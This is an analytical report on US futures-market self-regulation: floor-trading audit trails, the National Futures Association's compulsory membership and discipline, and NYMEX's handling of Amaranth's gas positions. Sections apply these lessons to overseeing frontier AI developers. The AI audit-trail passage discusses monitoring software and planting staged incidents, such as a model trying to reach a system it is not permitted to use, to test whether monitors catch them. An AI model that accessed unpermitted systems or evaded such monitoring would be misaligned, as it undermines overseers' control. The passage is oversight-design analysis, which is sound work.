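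*The Commodity Exchange Monopoly* (Markham, 1991) describes a 1933 case involving trades nearly identical to those investigated in 1989. The officials administering the Grain Futures Act decided that the trades might be fraudulent but were not manipulation, so the Act did not cover them. By 1989 the law and the exchanges' own rules clearly covered such trades, and the remaining problem was finding them.

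### What the exchanges had found for themselves

The exchanges relied heavily on other people to tell them about cheating. In 1988 the Mercantile Exchange opened 164 investigations, and 133 of them began with complaints or tips from customers, members or anonymous sources. Its own surveillance produced 30, and the CFTC referred one. But these figures make the exchange's surveillance look worse than it was, because complaints seldom led to punishment. GAO's March report gave the results for 1986 to 1988:

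| Source of inquiry, 1986–88 | Number | Led to discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Mercantile Exchange: complaints and referrals | 456 | 19 |
| Mercantile Exchange: own surveillance | 153 | 42 |
| Board of Trade: complaints and referrals | 238 | 22 |
| Board of Trade: staff observation, rumours, other departments | 49 | 7 |
| Board of Trade: computer runs | 2,159 | none by March 1989 |

The Mercantile Exchange's surveillance produced more than two-thirds of its disciplinary cases. In one case, the exchange caught an account manager who had been passing customers' profitable positions to his wife, sometimes through other traders. It expelled the couple and fined them $750,000.

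The Board of Trade did much worse. Its 2,159 computer runs produced two cases that staff could send to a disciplinary committee. The committee closed one and had not decided the other. The exchange's general counsel replied that complaints made better cases because they came with eyewitnesses. That is true of reported cases, but the customers in the soybean example had nothing to complain about, and the local had no reason to complain because he had been paid.

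Penalties were small for most of the decade. From 1984 to 1988 the Board of Trade imposed $788,000 in fines for abuses on the floor. In the first six months of 1989, after the investigation became public, it imposed $1,196,000. GAO reasonably took the increase at both Chicago exchanges as a sign of greater commitment, but the increase also suggests that the Board of Trade could have been tougher earlier. Over the five and a half years it penalised 64 people, compared with 177 at the Mercantile Exchange, which had less trading. GAO could not say whether either number was adequate because nobody knew how much cheating there was. The exchanges also could not supply figures for traders' incomes, so it was hard to tell how severe a fine would be for them.

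The CFTC had found some of these problems in its rule enforcement reviews. In 1986 it told the Board of Trade to do more to find abuses itself. In February 1989 it reported that inquiries still took too long and that the exchange's own investigations led to too little discipline. The exchange then promised to screen every trade and spend about $1 million on better software, and it moved to raise its maximum fine from $75,000 to $250,000. Publicity about the FBI investigation probably helped prompt these changes, since the CFTC had first criticized the exchange more than two years earlier.

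The reviews of the Mercantile Exchange are more troubling. In 1987 and 1988, while the FBI's operation was under way, CFTC staff judged the exchange's surveillance effective, although they recommended improvements. The surveillance may have been good by the standards of the time and still have missed what the agents were recording. CFTC staff looked at the alerts from exchanges' computer programs but did not test the programs. GAO suggested feeding the programs trading data with known violations to see how many they caught. The CFTC also could not compare exchanges, because each defined an investigation differently. The Board of Trade counted the results of computer screening, while COMEX counted only cases where staff had reviewed documents and found something suspicious.

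### Repairing the audit trail

GAO concluded that better records of trade times could have exposed most of the types of abuse in the indictments. It wanted the records to be independent of the traders, precise enough to show the sequence of each trader's deals, and complete, including the time a broker received an order. It left the method to the exchanges but wanted firm deadlines.

Congress largely adopted this approach in the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992, which put the one-minute standard into law and gave the larger exchanges until 28 October 1995 to meet heightened standards. Exchanges would have to receive trading data continually, in a form that traders could not alter, and the data would have to be independent, precise and complete. Most of these requirements applied only as far as practicable. GAO had already marked its recommendation on timing as implemented because a pending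 bill contained the requirement and exchanges had begun designing the equipment.

By the deadline, the CFTC had not found any of these exchanges in full compliance. GAO's *Futures Markets* (1996) reported that the two Chicago exchanges had not even shown that they met the old one-minute standard. The CFTC had tested whether their computers could narrow the time of a trade to a window of two minutes or less, and wanted them to do so for 90 per cent of accurately timed trades. The Board of Trade reached 41 per cent in the first test and 69 per cent in March 1996. The Mercantile Exchange went from 72 to 80 per cent.

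Part of the delay came from waiting for a hand-held terminal that the Chicago exchanges were developing to replace paper cards. The exchanges assured the CFTC that it would be ready by the deadline, so the CFTC put off requiring some improvements to the paper system. By June 1996 the exchanges had spent a combined $23.3 million, and the terminal was still not fully working.

The exchanges also had practical objections. When the CFTC asked floor traders to write down the times of some trades by hand, both Chicago exchanges tried it but refused to adopt it, saying it disrupted trading and would raise processing costs. The Board of Trade found that it made the computer's estimates less accurate because busy traders wrote the times down minutes late. That finding is plausible and a good reason not to rely on handwritten times. The exchanges also told Congress that recording when a broker received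 each order was not yet practicable, and the Board of Trade wanted the CFTC to weigh costs against benefits before demanding changes. The CFTC agreed that cost mattered but said the Act did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

The Act's ban on dual trading might have hurried the exchanges. It applied in busy markets unless an exchange could show, among other things, that its audit trail met the standards. But applying for an exemption suspended the ban until the CFTC decided, which it was supposed to do within 75 days or as soon as practicable. The CFTC wanted to settle the state of the audit trails first, and in September 1996 every application was still pending. An exchange with a poor audit trail could therefore keep allowing dual trading for years by applying. The Mercantile Exchange had already banned the practice in its busiest contracts.

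Electronic trading eventually solved the timing problem by replacing the pit. A computer records the price and time of a trade as it matches the orders, so a broker has no card to fill in afterwards. GAO anticipated this in 1989, when the Chicago exchanges were designing after-hours systems that would time all activity to a hundredth of a second. By the time CME Group closed most of its futures pits in 2015, nearly all futures trading was electronic.

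Some cheating continued after the change. In spoofing, a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. The records show every order and cancellation, but honest traders cancel orders too. When a Chicago jury convicted two former JPMorgan metals traders in 2022, the evidence included chat logs and testimony from former colleagues as well as trading records, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan gold traders found guilty in Chicago spoofing trial*.

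### An audit trail for AI developers

A frontier developer can keep records more easily than the old trading floors could, because its work already happens on computers that can log it automatically. An investigator would need records of how the company trains, tests and internally uses its models, including those not yet released.

| Activity | What the record should contain | Who could check it independently |
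|---|---|---|
| Training | Computing jobs, data and code used, saved versions of the model | The data-centre operator, for computing jobs |
| Testing | Every test run, with the model version, questions, answers and scoring method | Outside testers who repeat a sample |
| Internal use | What staff asked the model to do, what it did, and what systems it could reach | Inspectors with direct access to the logs |

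Developers would have to create nearly all of these records themselves, much as traders filled in their own cards. A data-centre operator can confirm how much computing a customer used, but some developers run their own data centres, and some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve. A law or an industry body's rules would therefore have to specify what developers must record and who outside the company may inspect those records.

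Test results would be the easiest records to distort, because a developer could repeat a test and report only the good results. If a model gave dangerous help with biological weapons in three of twenty test runs, the developer could report only the other seventeen. To address a similar problem, the CFTC proposed in 1989 that traders use numbered cards and account for every one, including spoiled or unused ones. An AI overseer could issue numbers for test runs in the same way, so that missing results would show. A developer could still run a test secretly first, and a small test might use too little computing for outsiders to notice.

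GAO's point about when a broker received an order also applies to AI developers. That time mattered because the broker's responsibility to the customer began then. The equivalent for a developer is when a worrying result reached someone with the power to stop training or delay a release. If nobody records that time, the company can later say it learned of the danger too late to act.

To guard against later editing, a developer could send the overseer a cryptographic hash of each day's logs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The overseer could then check the logs after an accident without holding the company's secrets beforehand. But the hash would not show that the logs were true when the developer made them. CFTC officials made much the same point about the hand-held terminals in 1996, since a trader could falsify data before entering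 it.

Even honest and complete logs from a developer would leave out much of what an investigator needs. An exchange can compare a customer's price with other prices at the same moment, but safety has no market price to use for comparison. The logs could show that a model passed a test, but not that the test was good or that the model would behave the same way outside testing. They would contain nothing about dangers that nobody had thought to test for. They also would not cover use by outsiders who download a model and run it on their own machines. As with spoofing, an investigator who wanted to know why a company ignored a warning would need its internal messages and staff testimony.

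The logs would also be too large for people to read, so developers and overseers would depend on software to flag suspicious events. The Board of Trade's 2,159 computer runs show how little such software can find. GAO suggested testing the software with known violations, and that would work here too. An overseer could plant staged incidents in a developer's logs, such as a model trying to reach a system it has no permission to use, and count how many the developer's monitors report.

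## The National Futures Association: compulsory membership and discipline

Good records help an overseer only if firms have to hand them over. The NFA cannot send anyone to prison, and most of its authority comes from the threat of ending a firm's membership, because a firm outside the NFA can do almost no futures business with the public.

### How membership became compulsory

In 1974 Congress added section 17 to the Commodity Exchange Act, which lets the CFTC register private associations of futures firms. The CFTC registered the NFA in 1981, and it is still the only one. Section 17, codified at *7 USC 21*, requires an association to admit any registered firm except those it may exclude on specified grounds. Established brokers therefore can't simply vote to keep out a new competitor.

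The CFTC also delegated licensing to the NFA. Firms and the individuals who sell futures for them must register federally. The NFA investigates applicants' backgrounds, including past rule violations and criminal records, and can refuse or restrict registration.

NFA Bylaw 1101 prohibits members from doing business with non-members that should have registered with the CFTC but have not, according to a presentation by FIA, the industry's trade association (2019). The bylaw imposes strict liability, according to FIA's *NFA Bylaw 1101 compliance* (2016), so a member can break it without knowing that the other firm was unregistered. Members therefore have good reason to check whom they deal with.

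This bylaw made many firms join the NFA before federal rules required them to. In 1983 the CFTC ordered brokers that hold customers' money to join, but it did not extend this requirement to swap dealers until 2012, or to fund operators, trading advisers and introducing brokers (who find customers but do not hold their money) until 2015. In the meantime, a fund that wanted to trade futures for the public needed a broker, which had to belong to the NFA. The bylaw barred the broker from taking the fund's orders unless the fund's operator was also a member.

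Expulsion from the NFA is a serious penalty because its rules bar every other member from handling customer trades for a futures broker it has expelled. The grain-elevator owners of the 1860s, by contrast, could leave the Chicago Board of Trade and go on storing grain.

### One case from investigation to court

In 2014 Chazon, a small firm, tried to leave the NFA to save money. It ran two commodity pools, which are funds that trade futures, and losses had reduced them to $125,000. Its founder, Lawrence Fejokwu, relied on an exemption for operators whose pools each have no more than 15 participants and together hold no more than $400,000, not counting the operator's own money. The pools had started with $1.6 million that another of Fejokwu's companies, Chazoneering, had passed through two foundations. If that money was really Fejokwu's, the exemption probably applied, but if it came from outside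 investors, the pools had been far over the $400,000 limit.

NFA staff asked for Chazoneering's 2011 bank statements. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Chazon QTA Quantitative Trading Artists, L.L.C. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, reproduced by FindLaw, Fejokwu supplied many other records, including later statements from a different company with nearly the same name, but withheld the 2011 statements. He argued that Chazoneering was not an NFA member and did not trade futures. The NFA then filed a complaint charging him and Chazon with failing to cooperate.

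NFA staff cannot issue a complaint themselves, so they take the case to the Business Conduct Committee. The CFTC's *Review of the Disciplinary Program of National Futures Association* (2002) likened the committee to a grand jury and said it rarely turned staff down. Most members then settle. Fejokwu instead went to a hearing, where the panel decided that he had refused wilfully and appeared to have tried to deceive the NFA about the two companies. The panel permanently barred him and Chazon.

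The NFA's Appeals Committee upheld the bar. It accepted that there was no evidence of fraud or harm to customers, but said the missing documents might have contained such evidence. This reasoning could count against someone who withholds records for an innocent reason. But if refusing to cooperate brought only a small fine, a member who had committed fraud would have good reason to refuse. The threat of a bar also let the NFA demand records from a company over which it had no direct authority.

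The CFTC affirmed the decision and adopted the NFA's reasons. In December 2018 the appeals court called the sanction severe but let it stand, more than four years after Chazon asked to leave. In an emergency, however, the NFA's president, with the agreement of the board or executive committee, can suspend a member at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

The government backs these demands for information. In 2011 the CFTC sued a trader, James Crombie, for giving the NFA false statements and documents, among other charges. A court permanently banned him from trading on CFTC-regulated markets for his own account (CFTC, 2019).

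The CFTC can also overrule the NFA. Under the regulation *Final decision by the Commission* in the Code of Federal Regulations, it can affirm, change, cancel or send back an NFA decision, and a tied vote leaves the decision in place. A member who knowingly skips the NFA's own appeal loses the right to this review. But the CFTC can give very brief reasons. In *MBH Commodity Advisors, Inc., and Jacob Bernstein v. National Futures Association*, the commissioners affirmed a decision in a few sentences "without opinion", which leaves outsiders little evidence of how closely they looked. The commission normally has five members, but by February 2026 only its chairman, Selig, remained, according to *CFTC Enforcement* (2026), a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. That weakens one of the main answers to constitutional doubts about private discipline, which is that a government body checks it.

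### How much discipline there is

NFA's *2025 Annual Review* (2025) reports 2,831 member firms, 37,057 individual associates and 512 employees on 30 June 2025. In the preceding year, the NFA took about 16,000 calls at its information centre and returned about $640,000 to more than 260 people. The review gives no totals for complaints, fines or expulsions, and the budget is in separate financial statements. Sexton told Congress that complaints were near all-time lows but gave no number.

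CFTC staff published much better figures in their 2002 review, which covered the eighteen months from January 1999 to June 2000:

| NFA activity | Number | Led to a formal complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of members | 1,201 | 17 |
| Inquiries from customer complaints, referrals and checks on advertising | 3,274 | 4 |
| Financial reports reviewed | 7,695 | 5 |

Only about one audit in seventy led to a formal complaint. That rate could be sensible if most faults were minor and members fixed them, but the NFA often had no proof of the fixes. CFTC staff compared successive audits of the same firms and found that 38 of 101 problems had recurred. For 18 of those, the NFA accepted another spoken promise to fix them. The sample over-represented firms already in trouble, so the typical member probably behaved better. The staff thought the programme was generally well designed, but told the NFA to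 get written evidence of corrections and take stronger action over repeated faults. Better follow-up could not have corrected faults that audits missed, and the NFA's audits of the broker Peregrine later failed to detect the theft of customers' money.

Recent penalties vary widely. The NFA can fine a member up to $500,000 per violation, twice the 2002 limit, according to CertFuel's *NFA Disciplinary Procedures*, an exam-preparation guide. In 2026, the New York Mercantile Exchange, part of CME Group, fined a broker $40,000 and suspended him for 30 business days for revealing customers' orders in 2020, according to a post on the traders' website NexusFi. The CFTC imposed penalties totalling $8,325,000 on ten firms in a single day in September 2025, according to Futures and Derivatives Law Report's *The CFTC's Completion of "Enforcement Sprint" Offers Insight* (2025). These examples involve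 different offences and are too few to show which body is toughest.

*How CFTC Enforcement Shifted In 2025 And What's Next* (Payne and Newman, 2025) describes how the CFTC brought more than 50 new cases a year until it cut back sharply in 2025. The CFTC also merged nine specialist enforcement task forces into two. These cuts may leave more cases to the NFA, but without the NFA's annual totals it is hard to tell whether it has taken them on.

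Even complete totals would be hard to interpret, because the number of cases can fall for several reasons. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US securities brokers, brought 431 cases in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) linked the latest fall to Washington's retreat from regulation. A securities lawyer quoted in CIO's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* pointed to fewer complaints in rising markets, a smaller number of brokers, and FINRA's current preference for having some problems fixed without punishment. Totals show that a body is active, but judging whether its penalties work also requires knowing how often it catches offenders and how much they gain.

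### When a penalty deters

The basic condition for deterrence is that the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If an offence earns $10,000 and the overseer catches one offender in five, the penalty has to be more than $50,000, because a smaller one would leave the offence profitable on average.

In one exchange case described by NexusFi, a trader made $1,390 by layering, a form of spoofing that uses several deceptive orders, and paid a $30,000 fine. The fine was large enough to deter if the trader expected the exchange to catch at least one such offence in about 22. That detection rate seems achievable on an electronic market, where every order is recorded. But nobody can count the cases that surveillance misses, and $1,390 understates the gain if the trader had done this many times before.

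CME's handling of a brokerage firm in the 1980s fails the test much more clearly. GAO reported in April 1991 that the CFTC had suspected the firm of high-pressure selling and had urged CME in 1986, 1987 and 1989 to improve how it detected this. CME waited three years to interview the firm's customers and then found no reason to go further. The CFTC charged the firm with fraud, and in September 1989 CME fined it $100,000. GAO also described two firms that the CFTC had accused of fraud, whose customers had paid $323 million in commissions and lost more than $460 million over five years. A firm that kept even a thousandth of such commissions as profit from fraud would come out ahead after a $100,000 fine, even if it was certain to be caught.

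Expulsion can deter cheating when fines are too small, because an expelled firm loses all its later futures business. If cheating would earn a broker $500,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, a fine would have to exceed $5 million to deter it. Expulsion would deter the same broker if its later futures business was worth more than $5 million, and no one would have to calculate or collect a fine.

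The NFA does not always expel repeat offenders. It examined Marex Spectron, a London-based commodities broker, in 2020 and filed a case in 2022 that named 18 unregistered brokers. The firm settled. Finance Magnates' *NFA Fines Marex Spectron for Repeat Unregistered Broker Violations* reports that one of the brokers flagged in 2020 arranged more than 50 trades for US customers between June 2021 and June 2024 while still unregistered. The NFA called the repeat findings "especially troubling" and fined the firm $350,000. The fine may have been reasonable for a licensing offence, but the earlier examination and case had not stopped the firm from repeating it.

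At the other extreme, some firms have so little future business to lose that expulsion barely hurts them. In the 1990s the NFA and the CFTC kept closing "boiler rooms", firms that used misleading, high-pressure calls to sell options, but the firms reopened under new names with many of the same brokers. The NFA responded by requiring firms that employed people from a business closed for sales fraud to hold more capital, record their sales calls and get their advertising approved in advance. According to Sexton, the large boiler rooms no longer exist.

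This works only if disciplinary records name the right people. Dennis Troyer invested through a broker who moved among several NFA members. One of those firms had settled with the NFA in 2011 by agreeing never to reapply for membership, but the NFA had not named the broker in that case, according to midpage's *Dennis Troyer v. National Futures Association* (2020). Troyer sued the NFA for failing to enforce its bylaw against people whose conduct had caused a firm's removal. A federal district court ruled for the NFA, according to Justia's *Dennis Troyer v. National Futures Association*. Settling with a firm saves the cost of a hearing, but it can leave the people responsible free to work elsewhere.

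### Who runs the NFA, and who checks it

The board listed in the 2025 review has 14 industry representatives and eight public ones. The public share is 36 per cent, about the same as the CFTC suggested for exchange boards in 2007. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and CME Group all have someone on the board. The executive committee has five industry members and three public ones. Industry representatives can therefore outvote the public representatives if they vote together.

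The NFA is funded by membership dues and by fees on the public's trading in listed futures. Sexton presents the lack of taxpayer funding as an advantage. It does protect the NFA from congressional budget cuts, and a broker that withholds its dues risks losing its membership. The fees also give the NFA a reason to want busy markets, much as exchanges do, although it does not run a market or compete for customers.

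A board like this needs a vigilant government supervisor, which it lacked in the 1980s. GAO identified 21 requirements for how self-regulators should audit members' sales practices. Between October 1986 and September 1989, the CFTC's reviews skipped an average of ten of these at each self-regulator, and eight at the NFA. Four people staffed the review programme. GAO also found 49 statements in the CFTC's reports that its working papers did not support, and 21 that the evidence contradicted. For example, the CFTC reported that the NFA had audited every broker it was supposed to in 1988, but GAO could confirm full audits at only 53 of the 72 brokers that needed them over two years.

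This is stronger evidence of weak supervision than of capture. GAO's criticism of how commissions were regulated comes closer to showing capture, because money was at stake. Self-regulators in the securities industry required commissions to be fair and reasonable, while the NFA and the futures exchanges only required firms to disclose them. Disclosure is a respectable alternative to controlling prices, but it would also suit brokers with high commissions. GAO wanted the CFTC to make the NFA adopt a fairness rule and report data on what firms charged. The CFTC refused both, saying existing requirements protected customers well enough. According to GAO's follow-up record, the CFTC did not carry out five of GAO's eight recommendations.

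The best evidence in the NFA's favour is its record on foreign exchange. Around 2000, many firms registered as futures brokers so that they could legally sell currency trades to the public. Their number eventually passed forty, less than 1 per cent of NFA members, but they accounted for 20 per cent of its arbitration cases and over half of its emergency actions. Federal appeals courts held that the trades were not futures, which left the CFTC unable to stop fraud in them. The NFA could still act because the firms were members, and it wrote rules on fraud, capital and conduct with the CFTC's approval. Congress gave the CFTC the missing powers in 2008.

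This is good evidence that an SRO can act where the law has a gap. It is weaker evidence that an SRO is independent of its industry, because the forex firms were few and the established brokers had little reason to defend them. Rules that cost the largest members money would be a harder test of independence. *NFA Seeks To Ease Member Requirements Regarding Annual Questionnaire Filings* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the NFA proposed to ease members' duties over annual questionnaires and branch-office supervision. The changes may only remove useless paperwork, but they can take effect ten days after filing unless the CFTC decides to review them.

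### Gatekeepers for frontier AI

An AI version of the non-dealing bylaw would need to restrict access to something frontier developers cannot do without, and computing power is the obvious choice. A law could forbid cloud providers from renting more than a set amount of it to any frontier developer outside the industry body. Holding providers strictly liable would give them a reason to find out who was really using their machines, since a developer could otherwise rent through several shell companies.

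Futures brokers enforce Bylaw 1101 partly because they could lose their own membership by ignoring it. Cloud providers would need to face a comparable penalty, especially those that own shares in a developer and would lose money by cutting it off. Developers with their own data centres, such as Google, could avoid the rule unless it also covered chip suppliers. The rule would also not reach a developer that trained its models abroad with a foreign provider.

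Government buyers could act sooner by requiring membership in their contracts. This would have little effect on a developer that sold mostly to consumers. The requirement would be stronger if the government also barred its contractors from using non-members' models on government work, because it would then pass down a chain of firms, as it does in futures. But an agency that had built its systems around one model would be reluctant to give it up.

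Whichever body controls entry to the industry, expelling one of a dozen very large developers would be much harder than expelling one of 2,831 futures firms. Customers of an expelled broker can move their accounts, but businesses that relied on an expelled developer might have to rebuild products. If dues depended on revenue, the industry body could also lose a third of its income. The developer would expect the government to step in before it was expelled. The NFA permanently barred Chazon, whose pools had $125,000 left, and fined the much larger Marex. Their offences were too different to prove that the NFA favours large firms, but an AI body would have only large members.

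A threat to suspend only new models would be more believable, since customers could keep using the old ones. It would also make the deterrence condition easier to apply. Suppose a developer skips three months of required safety testing to release a model early, and the model earns $1 billion a month. If the chance of detection is one in four, a fine would have to exceed $12 billion. If the overseer instead delayed the developer's next model, and that model was equally valuable, the delay would have to exceed twelve months. To set the delay, the overseer wouldn't need to know the revenue, only how much time the developer saved and roughly how often such offences are caught. The fine would have to be larger, and the delay longer, if releasing early also won customers who stayed.

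Licensing individuals would help where even suspending a developer seemed too disruptive. Developers could be required to name a registered person who approves each safety test and release, and the industry body could bar that person from such work at any member firm. A barred executive is easier to replace than a barred company, so the body would be more willing to use the penalty. Developers might give the job to someone too junior to stop a release, so the licence should go to whoever has that power, which in some companies may be the chief executive.

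## The change to core principles in 2000 and the Amaranth collapse

The NFA and the exchanges write their own rules, but Congress decides how much freedom they have to do so. In December 2000, Congress gave the exchanges much more freedom through the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. Six years later, the hedge fund Amaranth Advisors built enormous positions in natural gas on two exchanges, only one of which had to follow core principles.

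### What the 2000 Act changed

Exchanges had previously needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract and most new rules, and all followed much the same detailed requirements. CFTC staff proposed replacing this "one size fits all" system with flexible core principles, according to FindLaw's *CFTC Releases Plan for Market Deregulation*. In November 1999 the chairmen of Congress's two agriculture committees had urged the agency to lighten the burden on American futures markets so that they could compete better, as the CFTC's *A New Regulatory Framework for Trading Facilities, Intermediaries and Clearing Organizations* records. The agency published its new framework on 13 December 2000, eight days before Congress's own version became law. The CFTC's *A New Regulatory Framework for Clearing Organizations* (2000) gave the aims as promoting innovation, keeping the United States competitive and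 reducing risk to the financial system.

The Act matched the level of regulation to what a market traded and who traded there. *High Level Survey*, an overview of the amended law, lists two regulated kinds of market and two exempt kinds. Ordinary futures exchanges faced the heaviest regulation and had to follow all the core principles. The exempt kinds included "exempt commercial markets", which were electronic markets in energy or metals that only large companies and financial institutions could use. Critics called this exemption the "Enron loophole" because the energy company Enron had lobbied for it.

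Pirrong (2002), in the magazine *Regulation*, thought most of the changes were beneficial. He argued that so much trading had moved away from exchanges that a system built around them was obsolete, and he noted that many firms besides Enron had wanted the exemptions. Falvey and Kleit (2006), in *Commodity Exchanges and Antitrust*, credited the Act, new technology and globalisation with the first significant competition between American exchanges. That competition did occur, though Falvey had a stake in the subject as general counsel of a new exchange that was suing its established rivals.

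### From the statute to a limit on one trader

The 2000 Act contained 18 core principles for exchanges, and Congress expanded the list to 23 in 2010. This table compares four of them in the 2000 and current versions of the U.S. Code's *Designation of boards of trade as contract markets*.

| Subject | The exchange's duty in 2000 | Main additions in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of trading | "monitor trading to prevent manipulation, price distortion, and disruptions" of delivery or settlement | Monitor in real time; be able to reconstruct trades |
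| Position limits | Adopt "position limitations or position accountability for speculators, where necessary and appropriate" | Set no limit higher than the CFTC's own |
| Rule enforcement | "monitor and enforce compliance with the rules of the contract market" | Be able to detect, investigate and punish violations |
| Financial integrity | Have rules to keep brokers financially sound and protect customers' money | Little of substance |

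Some of these additions were already in the 2000 Act, which included real-time monitoring and trade reconstruction in a separate list of conditions for opening an exchange. Congress moved them into the principles in 2010.

A principle this short leaves many details for others to fill in. The CFTC supplies details partly through acceptable practices, which its *Core Principles and Other Requirements for Designated Contract Markets* (2012) treats as optional safe harbours, and partly through looser guidance on what an exchange should consider.

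The principle on position limits shows how the layers worked for natural gas in 2006. Congress required limits or "accountability" where appropriate. The CFTC added that for contracts ending in physical delivery, the limit in the final month should be no more than a quarter of the supply available for delivery. For energy contracts in earlier months, it asked only for accountability levels. A trader may exceed an accountability level, but the exchange can then demand an explanation and order the trader to cut the position.

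Congress had written this duty in one sentence, and the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) set specific limits in its rulebook. A trader could hold no more than 1,000 natural gas contracts in the last three days of trading. For other months, the accountability level was 12,000 contracts. In practice, a few NYMEX compliance officers used their judgement to decide what to do about each trader who exceeded that level, and they could raise it for that trader.

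### How the CFTC checks an exchange

The CFTC's main check on such judgements is the rule enforcement review. The CFTC's *Rule Enforcement Reviews of Designated Contract Markets* sets out the procedure:

1. Staff choose an exchange, the principles to test and a period to examine, usually the previous twelve months. One kind of review covers audit trails, the policing of abusive trades, discipline and the handling of disputes. Another covers market surveillance and position limits.
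2. They study the exchange's documents and computer systems and interview its compliance staff.
3. They write a detailed report with findings and recommendations, which the CFTC said in 2008 it published in nearly all cases.

Staff can also examine several exchanges against the same principle at once, which helps address GAO's earlier complaint that the agency could not compare exchanges.

The published results are mostly mild. A review of surveillance at NYMEX and its sister exchange COMEX found no deficiencies, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Issues Results of Rule Enforcement Review of NYMEX and COMEX*. FTF News' *CFTC Finds One Area for Improvement* reports a recommendation that the two exchanges keep better track of traders they exempt from position limits. Three reviews of CME Group's exchanges in 2014 found them generally compliant but with several deficiencies, according to FTF News.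 One of the three covered discipline at all four exchanges, which the CFTC (2017) later reviewed again. It found the programme "generally adequate" and made five recommendations, three about documentation, one about warning letters and one about monitoring suspensions.

It is hard to tell from these results whether an exchange changed anything. A second review of the same subject gives some indication, but the CFTC labels only one of its dozens of reviews from 1998 to 2017 as a follow-up, at the Chicago Board of Trade in 2002. The clearest response by an exchange came from the Board of Trade in 1989, when newspapers were covering the FBI investigation.

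The reviews are also slow. The CFTC (2010) published its findings on the Chicago exchanges about 20 months after the end of the year examined, and the CFTC (2011) took as long to report on NYMEX and COMEX. The CFTC's *Market Surveillance Rule Enforcement Review of the New York Mercantile Exchange* (2016) came out 19 months after its review period ended. Such a delay is acceptable for judging whether a compliance department is sound, but far too long for stopping a trader. The CFTC's list shows no review of NYMEX between 2004 and 2008, so none came out while Amaranth was trading.

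### Amaranth's position in natural gas

Amaranth managed about $8 billion. Its lead energy trader, Brian Hunter, bet mainly that gas for winter delivery would become more expensive relative to gas for summer delivery. The fund bought winter contracts and sold summer ones, so it gained when the difference in price, called the spread, widened.

The main account of what followed is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), which draws on millions of trading records. Amaranth at times held 100,000 contracts for a single delivery month, equal to about 5 per cent of the gas the United States used in a year. A one-cent change in price changed the value of a position that size by $10 million.

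NYMEX could not see much of Amaranth's trading. The IntercontinentalExchange (ICE), an exempt commercial market, offered a gas swap that paid out according to the final price of NYMEX's gas futures contract, so traders treated the two as interchangeable. By 2006, ICE often had as much gas trading as NYMEX, despite NYMEX's advantage as the established market. NYMEX spent $6.2 million a year on regulation and had nearly 60 employees working on it. ICE had to keep records and obey the general bans on fraud and manipulation, but it had no duty to monitor trading or limit the size of traders' positions.

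NYMEX had plenty of warning from its own data. Amaranth exceeded the accountability level in almost every month of 2006, and staff usually responded by raising the level. The level for May gas had reached 25,000 contracts by early April, and in June a reviewer recommended 40,000 for any month. Amaranth also broke the stricter limit for the last days of trading. On 23 February it held 3,646 contracts, although its exemption allowed only 2,500, up from the standard 1,000. NYMEX, whose rules did not count a first breach as a violation, sent a warning letter then and another in May.

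On 31 July Amaranth bought nearly 26,000 contracts for March 2007 and sold about 24,000 for April. The spread between those months jumped 72 cents in a day. MotherRock, a fund run by a former chairman of NYMEX, had made the opposite bet. It could not meet its margin call and soon closed.

On 8 August, NYMEX finally told Amaranth to reduce its short position in September futures, which equalled about 45 per cent of all the exchange's open contracts for that month. Amaranth did so by moving much of the position into October. On 10 August, NYMEX told the fund that its 63 per cent share of October futures was also unacceptable.

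| Date | Short September futures on NYMEX | Short October futures on NYMEX |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 53,979 | 47,995 |
| 8 August | 48,600 | 55,650 |
| 9 August | 24,290 | 73,210 |
| 10 August | 24,277 | 63,994 |

By 11 August NYMEX was comfortable with Amaranth's September position, but the fund was rebuilding it on ICE. Across both exchanges, Amaranth was short 56,423 September contracts on 21 August and 104,707 by 29 August. Hunter had told another trader in April that a nice thing about ICE was that it had "no expiration limits".

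With only a partial view, NYMEX could misjudge the direction of Amaranth's position as well as its size. On 24 July its records showed the fund long 24,136 October contracts, but the fund had also sold 21,881 on ICE, which left it almost neutral.

The September contract expired on 29 August. NYMEX had asked Amaranth not to trade heavily in the last half hour, and the fund stopped trading at about 1.15 pm. A rival, Centaurus, kept buying, mostly on ICE, and the price rose about 60 cents in the final hour. Amaranth lost nearly $600 million that day. It complained to NYMEX that somebody had pushed the price up artificially. Senate staff thought this was probably right, but added that Amaranth's own trading that morning could also be said to have moved the price artificially.

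Amaranth's margin requirements had passed $3 billion by 8 September, and it could no longer afford to support prices by buying more. The March–April spread fell from $2.49 on 25 August to 58 cents on 21 September. If the fund had still held its 59,000 March contracts from the end of July, offset by an equal short position in April, that fall alone would have cost it about $1.1 billion. On 20 September it sold its energy positions to JPMorgan Chase and another hedge fund, Citadel, and then liquidated everything else.

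Some observers took Amaranth's collapse as proof that the market worked, since a reckless trader had ruined itself without bringing down anyone else. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations disagreed, citing utilities that had bought winter gas at inflated prices. The Municipal Gas Authority of Georgia put its customers' loss at $18 million. That figure is the difference between what the authority paid and what gas later cost, so part of it may be the ordinary cost of insuring against a cold winter. But MotherRock's failure and the size of the price jumps on days when Amaranth traded heavily are good evidence that Amaranth harmed others.

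The penalties were small and came years after the collapse. Amaranth paid $7.5 million in 2009 to settle the CFTC's charges of attempted manipulation. The federal energy regulator fined Hunter $30 million, but an appeals court overturned the fine in 2013 because only the CFTC had authority over futures. Hunter settled with the CFTC for $750,000 in 2014.

### Closing the gap

In June 2006, before Amaranth collapsed, Senate staff recommended putting ICE under the CFTC's oversight. The CFTC could already demand data from an exempt market like ICE by a "special call", but it began using this power to get regular reports on ICE's gas positions only in October 2006, a month after the collapse.

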